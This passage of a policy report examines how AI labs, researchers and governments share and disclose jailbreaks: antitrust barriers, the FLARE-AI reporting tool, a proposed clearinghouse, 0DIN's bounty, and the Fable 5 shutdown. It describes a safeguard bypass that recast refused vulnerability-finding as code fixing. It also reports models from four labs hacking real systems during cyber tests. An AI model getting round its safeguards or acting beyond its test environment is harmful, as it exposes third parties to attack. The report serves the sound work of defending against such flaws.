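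It is harder to say how much of the labs' silence antitrust law causes. The *Just Security* article calls it a central factor, but concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. It was written by people who had drafted a proposal for an exemption and supported a bill to create one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are sceptical and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. OpenAI's own conduct gives sceptics some support. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, describes a September briefing at which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revealed that the company had been working with its two main rivals for several weeks, and said that collective safety mattered more than obtaining an exemption. By then, the Forum's members had been exchanging jailbreaks for some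 time under existing law. Antitrust law therefore probably delays and narrows these exchanges more than it prevents them.

### Legal protection in late 2026

The closest existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange certain information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Just Security considers it too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover the new risks from AI. For example, a jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen needn't involve hacking a computer. The Act's future is also uncertain. In June 2026, ArcaMax reported that political objections had helped delay a long-term renewal.

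Companies have little official guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and by August 2026 they had issued no equivalent of the 2014 statement for AI. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. The lawyer Evan Miller, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

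Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a more specific protection in July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt exchanges of information about listed AI security risks, including AI that substantially facilitates the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons. The exemption would probably cover most serious jailbreaks, but not one that only helps people write fraudulent emails. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) names the Forum as one channel companies could use and lists Google among the bill's supporters. Another supporter, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, expects companies to "lose the excuse for staying silent".

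Suppose Anthropic sends Google a jailbreak that yields instructions for a nerve agent, and a customer later sues both companies for conspiring against competition. Under the bill, Anthropic would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose. Google would have to use the material for security and have internal controls that limit other uses. The bill's exemption would not cover any exchange of price information between the two companies. If they had agreed to withhold their models until both were repaired, they would have needed to notify the Justice Department beforehand.

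Congress seems unlikely to pass the bill soon. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Kitson saw little chance of progress on AI legislation before the end of the year.

By then the exemption had become part of a larger dispute about whether labs may agree to slow down AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a private antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating such a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration is hostile to a broad exemption that would permit one. In November most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption and preferred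 guidance from the agencies. But the Chamber had asked them about coordinated slowdowns, and their objections are much weaker when applied to exchanging jailbreaks.

Guidance would also protect companies less than a statute would, because it cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing. The Schiff–Banks bill would deal with that problem for jailbreak reports, but it also covers agreements to delay AI models, and most of the opposition is to that part. A bill limited to exchanging information might pass more easily.

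## Sending one report to every affected developer

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is open only to its members, so an independent researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately. If it gets dangerous biology information from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, she has to use four channels, each with its own terms. If she signs the NDA for OpenAI's bounty first, she may no longer be free to tell the other three companies.

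Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They and others want a researcher to be able to write one report that reaches everybody who needs it. Their proposals differ over who chooses the recipients, who keeps the report, and whether anyone can press a slow developer to act.

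### Twelve reporting systems compared

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security coordinators and AI incident databases. Nine allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations, and only three accept anonymous reports.

The eight include forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these are mainly for security vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak may be out of scope. The survey also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Even if a company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a researcher has no assurance that it will pass her report on.

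The forms also differ in length, from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one from MITRE, an American research nonprofit. A longer form helps the recipient act quickly, but fewer people will finish it. Most of the systems record only a model's name. A developer also needs to know the version and whether the researcher used it through a website, an API or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or plans to, which affects how urgently a developer must respond.

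### The coordination centre proposed in 2025

In 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a remedy that begins with a standard flaw report. A researcher would identify the system, record when she tested it, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. She would also add tags to help the recipient decide what to fix first.

Each developer would run a reporting programme that accepts anonymous reports and lets the researcher stay in touch while the developer fixes the flaw. The programme would also offer her a safe harbour unless there was evidence that she had broken its rules for testers. This protection matters more when a report goes to twelve companies, since all twelve may suspect that she violated their usage policies.

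A new body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, would receive the reports and forward them to everyone who might help fix the flaws. These could include developers, suppliers of training data, websites that host models, companies that build apps on them and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaws later. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the embargo and help settle requests for more time.

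Sending a report to many recipients suits some AI flaws better than others. If a model gives bad mental health advice, a company that has built a counselling app on it may want to withdraw the app at once. If the flaw is a jailbreak of a hosted model, companies with apps built on the model don't need the prompt, because the model's developer can usually fix the flaw for all of them. Companies that run their own copies of an open-weight model are an exception.

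### Filing a report in FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is an open-source website that puts much of this proposal into practice. A report takes eight steps.

The researcher with the biology jailbreak would first answer three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could somebody with bad intentions use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If she answers yes to the last question, the site refers her to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Her other two answers determine which of four types of report she files. A jailbreak would presumably count as a vulnerability if nobody has misused it, and as a security incident if criminals have already used it.

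She then enters her contact details and selects the affected systems, and the site shows her the usage policies that apply to them. Next she describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and estimates how severe and how common it is. She can also attach evidence and say when she intends to publish. Only six of the form's fields, which can number up to 30, are required.

In the last step, she downloads the report as a file that other organisations' software can read. She can stop there and send it herself, since FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default. Or she can choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and incident databases. The site has already ticked the ones that match her answers. In the full design, developers receive all the technical details and incident databases receive only public information.

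The ticked boxes save time, but many people will probably accept whatever the site suggests. For a weapons jailbreak, the safest default would be to tick only the developers of the affected models and perhaps a professional coordinator such as CERT/CC.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 to design the form. Nine worked for AI developers and one for the Frontier Model Forum. People who report flaws wanted a short form and people who receive them wanted a detailed one, so most fields are optional. Security researchers also warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports as well as their exact wording.

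### FLARE-AI since its launch

In their July announcement, Zhu and colleagues described the FLARE-AI site as a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Usage figures since then don't appear to be public, and neither do the names of any researchers who have reported a jailbreak through it. The only users its developers describe are security researchers who tried early versions by filing flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system increases the number of reports or improves coordination, so for now the case for it rests on its design.

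FLARE-AI's most useful connection is probably the one to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a reporter can have FLARE-AI send her report to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. Specialists there review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can look for affected companies the reporter never considered, which a form cannot do reliably.

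CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline may be too short for a dangerous jailbreak, and its stated reasons for waiting longer don't clearly cover such a case. Before sending the prompt, a researcher with a biology jailbreak would be wise to ask how CERT/CC would apply the deadline.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider FLARE-AI a concrete first step, but point out that it depends on labs choosing to engage. They propose a clearinghouse that would do much more than forward reports.

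The researcher would first prove her identity and sign a narrow NDA. The clearinghouse would grade her jailbreak against a rubric that all the leading labs had helped write, and outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous. It would then notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the labs to make a reasonable fix. During the embargo, it could help the labs share defences, for example by securely hosting a dataset for training their classifiers.

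After the embargo, the researcher would receive a bounty funded by the participating labs and could publish her work under her own name. For each model, the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks people had found, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope these figures would also give regulators a basis for mandatory repair deadlines.

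The identity check would exclude some of the people anonymous reporting is meant to protect, such as a tester who fears losing her account. But a body that pays for weapons jailbreaks needs to know whom it is paying and to guard against doctored examples that could corrupt a classifier. The body could keep the researcher's name on file but withhold it from the labs, which would remove most of the fear of retaliation.

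A clearinghouse could also find out which models a jailbreak affects. If developers gave it permission in advance, it could run tests that usage policies bar independent researchers from running, and warn only the companies that need to act. The US government has a clearinghouse, but according to the law firm Steptoe it deals with software vulnerabilities.

### What 0DIN already does

Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, already does part of this. It buys jailbreaks that affect several companies' models, coordinates between the finders and those companies, and later publishes summaries.

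0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists ten such summaries, four about jailbreaks that worked on multiple models and six about jailbreaks of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3. Each has a severity rating and a short paragraph on the type of trick, and some include a test score. None includes the prompt, but a reader can learn what kind of disguise worked and, in a few cases, perhaps enough to build something similar.

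All ten jailbreaks are rated "low" severity, including one with a test score of 98. For jailbreaks like these, publishing the type of trick probably does little harm and helps other researchers. The summaries are weak evidence about how well 0DIN's approach would work for a universal biology jailbreak, where even a paragraph about the method could be dangerous. They also don't include how long each company took to fix the problem, which is one of the figures Barton-Cooper and Gleave most want to see.

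| | FLARE-AI | Proposed clearinghouse | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Launched as a demo | Not yet built | In operation |
| Who selects the recipients | The reporter | The clearinghouse | 0DIN coordinates with affected companies |
| Who grades the jailbreak | Each recipient | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists | 0DIN |
| Payment to the finder | None | Bounty funded by labs | Bounty |
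| What the public sees | Nothing, unless the reporter or a recipient publishes | Figures for each model, and the finder's own account | Short summaries |

### More recipients, more leaks

Every additional recipient could leak the jailbreak. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4% for four recipients, 11% for twelve and 33% for forty.

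An extra recipient is worth the risk mainly if it has something to repair. The earlier worked example had a jailbreak that works on four developers' models. With the same rates of misuse and repair times, and assuming that any leak happens immediately and alerts every developer, telling all four leads to about 70 expected cases. Adding a fifth recipient with nothing to fix raises this to about 77, while telling only three of the four affected developers raises it to about 140. A clearinghouse should therefore share the jailbreak readily with affected developers and be strict with everyone else, including agencies and databases that could do their work with a description alone.

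A clearinghouse could also limit its embargo to security vulnerabilities, which would leave its staff with far fewer dangerous prompts to protect. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates these vulnerabilities from most other problems with a model's behaviour. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, among which it counts universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses in safeguards against cyber or biological misuse.

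### Waiting for the slowest developer

Software companies whose products share a flaw often try to release their patches on the same day, because attackers can study the first patch to learn how to attack products that are still unpatched. Developers of hosted AI models have less need to wait for one another, because a fix such as a new classifier runs on the developer's own computers, where outsiders cannot inspect it. Anthropic could therefore fix its model on day three and OpenAI on day eight without revealing the jailbreak. However, attackers who already knew the jailbreak would notice that it had stopped working and might move to a model that was still vulnerable.

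A slow developer therefore delays publication more than it delays other companies' repairs. Suppose three developers finish within ten days, and on day 30 the fourth asks for another month. The three have little to lose by agreeing, but the researcher waits longer for credit, and the fourth company's customers keep using a vulnerable model without knowing it. If the clearinghouse refuses and publishes on schedule, it gives attackers a method that still works on that model, but if it always agrees, developers will learn that they can ignore the deadline.

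A clearinghouse could reduce the conflict by setting separate dates for different parts of the report. On day 30 it could announce that a serious jailbreak exists and how many developers have fixed it, which would put pressure on the fourth developer without helping attackers much. It could withhold the method until the last major model is fixed or a final deadline passes. For weapons jailbreaks, it might never release the full prompt.

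Someone also needs the authority to set these dates. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a five-stage response plan for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, under which the software's maintainers decide who learns first. That works when one group is responsible for the program. Four rival labs whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak have no common maintainer, and each has reasons to prefer a date that suits its own repair schedule.

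### Irregular's notice to four labs

In the summer of 2026, four labs learned of a shared problem within days of one another, but their announcements were spread over seven weeks. The case involved security incidents during testing, not jailbreaks, but it shows what can happen when an intermediary warns several competitors without a common publication date.

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems during tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular had mistakenly left an exercise connected to the internet, and the fictional company that models were supposed to attack shared its name with a real website.

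Anthropic found three incidents in its own records on 24 July and notified Irregular on 27 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and also told it about related incidents at other labs (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular said it told the relevant developers in late July, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

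The announcements took much longer. Meta's came on 5 August, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had known about the incidents since the end of July but felt they did not require public disclosure.

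| Lab | When it learned of the problem | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | End of July | 18 September |

Irregular let its customers speak first. On 7 August, it declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", but it published that explanation before Google's confirmation. The public therefore had an incomplete list of the labs involved until September.

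The delay probably exposed few people to further harm. Irregular had fixed the test environment before Anthropic's announcement, and says it made sure the affected parties were notified. A transferable jailbreak would have been more dangerous, because the first lab to publish ends confidentiality for the whole group. If Anthropic had described one on 30 July, attackers could have tried it on the other three labs' models while those labs were still making repairs.

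Irregular depends on the labs for business, so it can't easily impose a date on them. A clearinghouse would face similar pressure if the labs paid for its bounties. Its position would be stronger if its founding rules set the length of the embargo, the grounds for extending it and the consequences of publishing early. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on a framework for sharing sensitive evidence such as transcripts.

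### Developers that never join

A clearinghouse can send a report to a developer that hasn't joined, but it cannot make the developer read it or keep it confidential. It could first warn the company that a serious jailbreak affects its model, then send the prompt once a named employee has accepted the embargo. This would protect the prompt from careless recipients, but it wouldn't help the users of a company that ignores the warning.

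Some developers may be absent because nobody has involved them. Longpre and colleagues consulted seven AI developers about FLARE-AI: Hugging Face, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA. They list neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese company, and they acknowledge that most of the organisations they consulted were North American or European. They also acknowledge that small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect their systems to FLARE-AI.

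Warning every affected developer makes the clearinghouse harder to fund, because a lab can refuse to contribute and still receive the reports. Warning only the labs that pay would leave other companies' users exposed in order to punish their developers. The clearinghouse would probably do better to send urgent warnings to every affected developer and reserve extra services, such as the shared dataset for training classifiers, for labs that contribute.

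### Where to keep the reports

An attacker who broke into a clearinghouse might find working jailbreaks for every major model in one place. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract such attacks. FLARE-AI avoids the problem by not storing reports.

This solution leaves no record, so nobody can recognise duplicates, remind a slow developer or calculate the average time to repair. It also does not remove the danger entirely. If a researcher sends a jailbreak to twelve organisations, each has its own copy, and the least careful may keep it in an ordinary email inbox.

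A clearinghouse would need to keep only one example of each technique, because developers can train a classifier from a single working jailbreak. After the last repair, it could delete the harmful outputs and keep the grade, the dates and the names of the affected models, which are enough for its published statistics. It would have more reason to keep the prompt than the outputs, because developers may want to check that an old jailbreak doesn't work on their next model. It could store the prompts on computers with no internet connection and run those checks itself, so that it wouldn't have to send the prompts out again.

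## When a government is told: the Fable 5 case

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to notify governments and developers of serious jailbreaks at the same time. But a government may act on a report as well as pass it on. In June 2026 the US government learned of a narrow jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and about a day later Anthropic shut the model down for every customer.

### From release to shutdown

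Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

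Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why it had tested the model.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw both models. Shortly after 5 p.m. in Washington, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls. Anthropic now needed government approval before it could give foreign nationals access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had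 no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that a call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead counts the 90 minutes from the letter. In all three accounts, Anthropic had less than a day, which is hardly enough time to retrain and test a safety classifier.

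### Who asked for the finding, and who passed it on

Herrera and Nolan's sources familiar with Amazon say that Jassy brought up the jailbreak on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs. Axios describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report.

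Amazon has not said publicly whether the government asked first about Fable 5. Its spokesperson said that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks", which could mean that the government did ask first, but added that the company doesn't share the details of such discussions.

Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted the administration, while GeekWire, summarising the same reporting, counts Amazon among the five. Neither outlet names the other companies or describes what they reported, so the companies may have found their own jailbreaks or only repeated what they had heard about Amazon's.

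The government was already uneasy about Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 more organisations than they had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The jailbreak report was therefore probably the trigger for the order but not the only cause, and a similar report about another company might not have led to an order.

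### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer who has criticised NDAs. In her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its fixes into test scripts, in several steps and partly by hand. An attacker could use the same process to locate flaws, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

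Moussouris argued that this was not a jailbreak. She thought Fable 5 was working as intended, because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repair. By the usual definition it was a minor jailbreak, since the researchers obtained help that the safeguards had just refused. Anthropic calls it a bypass, but places the behaviour within its safety margin of probably harmless requests. Moussouris's argument therefore better supports the claim that the behaviour was not dangerous than the claim that it was not a jailbreak.

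Anthropic's tests support her view of the danger. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the shutdown, mentions only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but others can easily repeat the comparison because it uses models that anyone can access. GeekWire reports that Andrew Morris, the founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, also thought the information was far from dangerous.

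Many security professionals agreed. On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories that evening, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing. They could speak with authority about what other models can do, but were less well placed to judge the finding itself. Moussouris said she was the only outside expert to have read the report, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*.

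The administration maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Lutnick's letter gave no specifics, according to Anthropic, and by that evening the government had provided only verbal evidence. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set.

The administration has a better argument than the report alone gives it, because Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. A trick that gets past Fable 5's safeguards for a routine task might, with more work, get past them for a dangerous one. A weaker model could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in this test, but it would be less useful to an attacker who went further. But this risk is a reason to investigate the technique quickly, and Anthropic found that the technique exposed none of the abilities that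 set Mythos 5 apart.

The administration also objected to how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there was a "lack of seriousness" about the release, and that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. The choice of reviewer apparently made things worse. Kahn cites an unnamed source who told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Anthropic had chosen her, and she signed the open letter, though Willison (2026) quotes her telling The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. The administration would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer whom both sides had accepted in advance.

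### The repair and the return of access

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. The classifier works in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Moussouris was too pessimistic in predicting that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed", but she was right that trying to fix it would weaken the model for defenders.

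The repair may have done little to protect the public. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could already find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A user who tries the technique may therefore still get much the same help.

According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old safeguards, whose failure had prompted the order, and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

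On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

The word "approve" is awkward for the administration. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed ten days before the shutdown, sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. Under Section 3(c), that framework cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence to release a model. Lutnick relied on export-control law instead. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at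 the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed those powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

### Anthropic's promise to notify the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate officials, and share the resulting safeguards so the government could test them. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models before release, and said it would join the vulnerability clearinghouse that the executive order had created.

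Anthropic didn't define "significant", set a deadline or name the officials it would tell. If it uses its draft severity scale to decide what counts, the technique that led to Fable 5's shutdown would probably score zero. A government relying only on this promise might never have heard about the technique. That could be the right result for a harmless finding, but it leaves officials dependent on the developer's judgement in cases where they might disagree with it.

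Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap in biology, because the bounties' NDAs have no clear exception for governments. A participant who found a jailbreak that produced weapon instructions could need the developer's consent to warn the officials responsible for stopping such weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an exception for notifying governments, which would be easy to add and would not make anything public.

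### The federal clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the executive order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteered. Its tasks are to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving vulnerabilities.

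Neither the order nor the announcement mentions jailbreaks. Section 3 of the order deals with the models themselves, but K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that this section is separate from Gold Eagle. Anthropic listed its participation under sharing information about safeguards, so it may have expected Gold Eagle to have a broader role. But Gold Eagle is designed to handle flaws that AI models find in other software, not flaws in a model's own safeguards, such as jailbreaks.

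Gold Eagle would have had almost nothing to do in the Fable 5 case. The flaws in Amazon's report were either already known or planted by the researchers, so nobody needed a new patch. The government was alarmed by the prompting technique, which falls outside Gold Eagle's stated tasks.

A jailbreak report could still reach the same system that Gold Eagle uses. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes that Gold Eagle receives outside reports through VINCE, the CERT/CC platform that also accepts jailbreak reports from FLARE-AI. Anyone who reports a jailbreak this way should ask CERT/CC who in government will be able to read the report, because FLARE-AI's developers and the White House describe the platform's purpose differently.

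Gold Eagle has developed since July, but as a tool for software flaws. In August CISA introduced a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and supports validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

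Extending Gold Eagle to jailbreaks would give researchers a federal contact, but the programme's security is a concern. When it began, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Treasury manages the programme, and Bracken's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (1 December 2026) reported that attackers had breached a Treasury system. The breach is a reason to send jailbreak prompts only to the government's testers, though it doesn't mean the attackers reached Gold Eagle.

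Another concern is whether whoever receives jailbreak reports also controls access to the models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC source who expected Gold Eagle to decide which companies could use new AI models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that participation is voluntary. If the source is right, a developer that reported a jailbreak to Gold Eagle would give evidence against its own product to the body that decides who may use it.

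### What a government can add

Governments have good reasons to want these reports. An official with access to competent testers can check a developer's severity rating. A government can warn hospitals, banks or power companies about a likely attack without revealing the method, and may know from its intelligence agencies that a particular group is trying to do what the jailbreak makes possible. It can also put pressure on a developer that ignores everyone else, and SpaceXAI would have found a call from the Commerce Department harder to ignore than Barton-Cooper's report.

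The power to remove a model helps make that pressure effective, but it also makes reporting riskier for developers. In an invented example, a developer loses 100 points if the government orders a shutdown. If the developer reports a jailbreak, there is a 5% chance of a shutdown, so the expected loss is 5 points. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that somebody else tells the government, which then orders a shutdown 30% of the time. The expected loss from silence is 0.10 × 0.30 × 100 = 3 points, so the developer does not report the jailbreak.

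Reports from third parties can reverse this. If the chance of somebody else telling the government is above about 17%, a developer does worse by staying silent than by reporting. The Fable 5 case may therefore encourage developers to contact officials before a competitor does. Developers might then report every trivial bypass to protect themselves, and officials would struggle to find the serious ones.

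A government could get more useful reports by promising developers time for repairs. If a developer that reports promptly faces only a 1% chance of a shutdown, its expected loss falls to 1, and reporting is better even when nobody else is likely to tell the government. The promise would have to be public to work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the administration was keeping its rules for leading models private. A developer that can't read the rules can't estimate its risk, and will probably assume the worst after what happened to Anthropic.

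Outside finders may hesitate to report a jailbreak too. A security researcher who depends on Fable 5 for her own work and only wants one gap closed might keep quiet if she thinks her report could leave her and every other defender without the model for weeks.

### Reports as a weapon between competitors

A company that finds a jailbreak in a rival's model can tell the rival, which will probably fix it. If the company tells the government instead, it might get the rival's product taken off the market. An accurate finding can still mislead officials if the company leaves out that its own model responds the same way.

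There is little evidence that Amazon had this motive. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. Amazon also told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Jassy raised concerns about every leading developer. But Amazon develops its own models, and one of its engineers told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that the company had "snitched". The motives of the other companies that called are harder to assess, because the public doesn't know who they are.

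The order would have helped Anthropic's competitors whatever the callers intended. It removed two Anthropic models and left GPT-5.5 on sale, although GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. If the government applies it to only one company, every other company has a reason to look for jailbreaks in that company's models and report them to the government.

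Officials could reduce the incentive by running the reported prompts on competing models before they restrict anything. If a jailbreak works equally well on five models, they have reason to contact all five developers. They could also ask the reporting company when it told the developer and whether the two compete, questions an honest finder would lose very little by answering.

Anthropic's rivals have reason to support such rules, since the government could restrict their models too. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, sees the Fable 5 restrictions as evidence that AI needs predictable procedures and expert review. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it also wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

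### The British alternative

The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government, but it tests models and helps developers improve their safeguards rather than deciding what they may sell. Before Fable 5 was released, the institute, the US government and private testers tried to break the model's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

In July the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the White House agreed to extend the release beyond a small group. The newsletter compares this with the events that forced Fable 5 offline. The GPT-5.6 Sol findings were more serious, because a universal jailbreak gives an attacker far more than help with fixing code, but the model stayed on the market.

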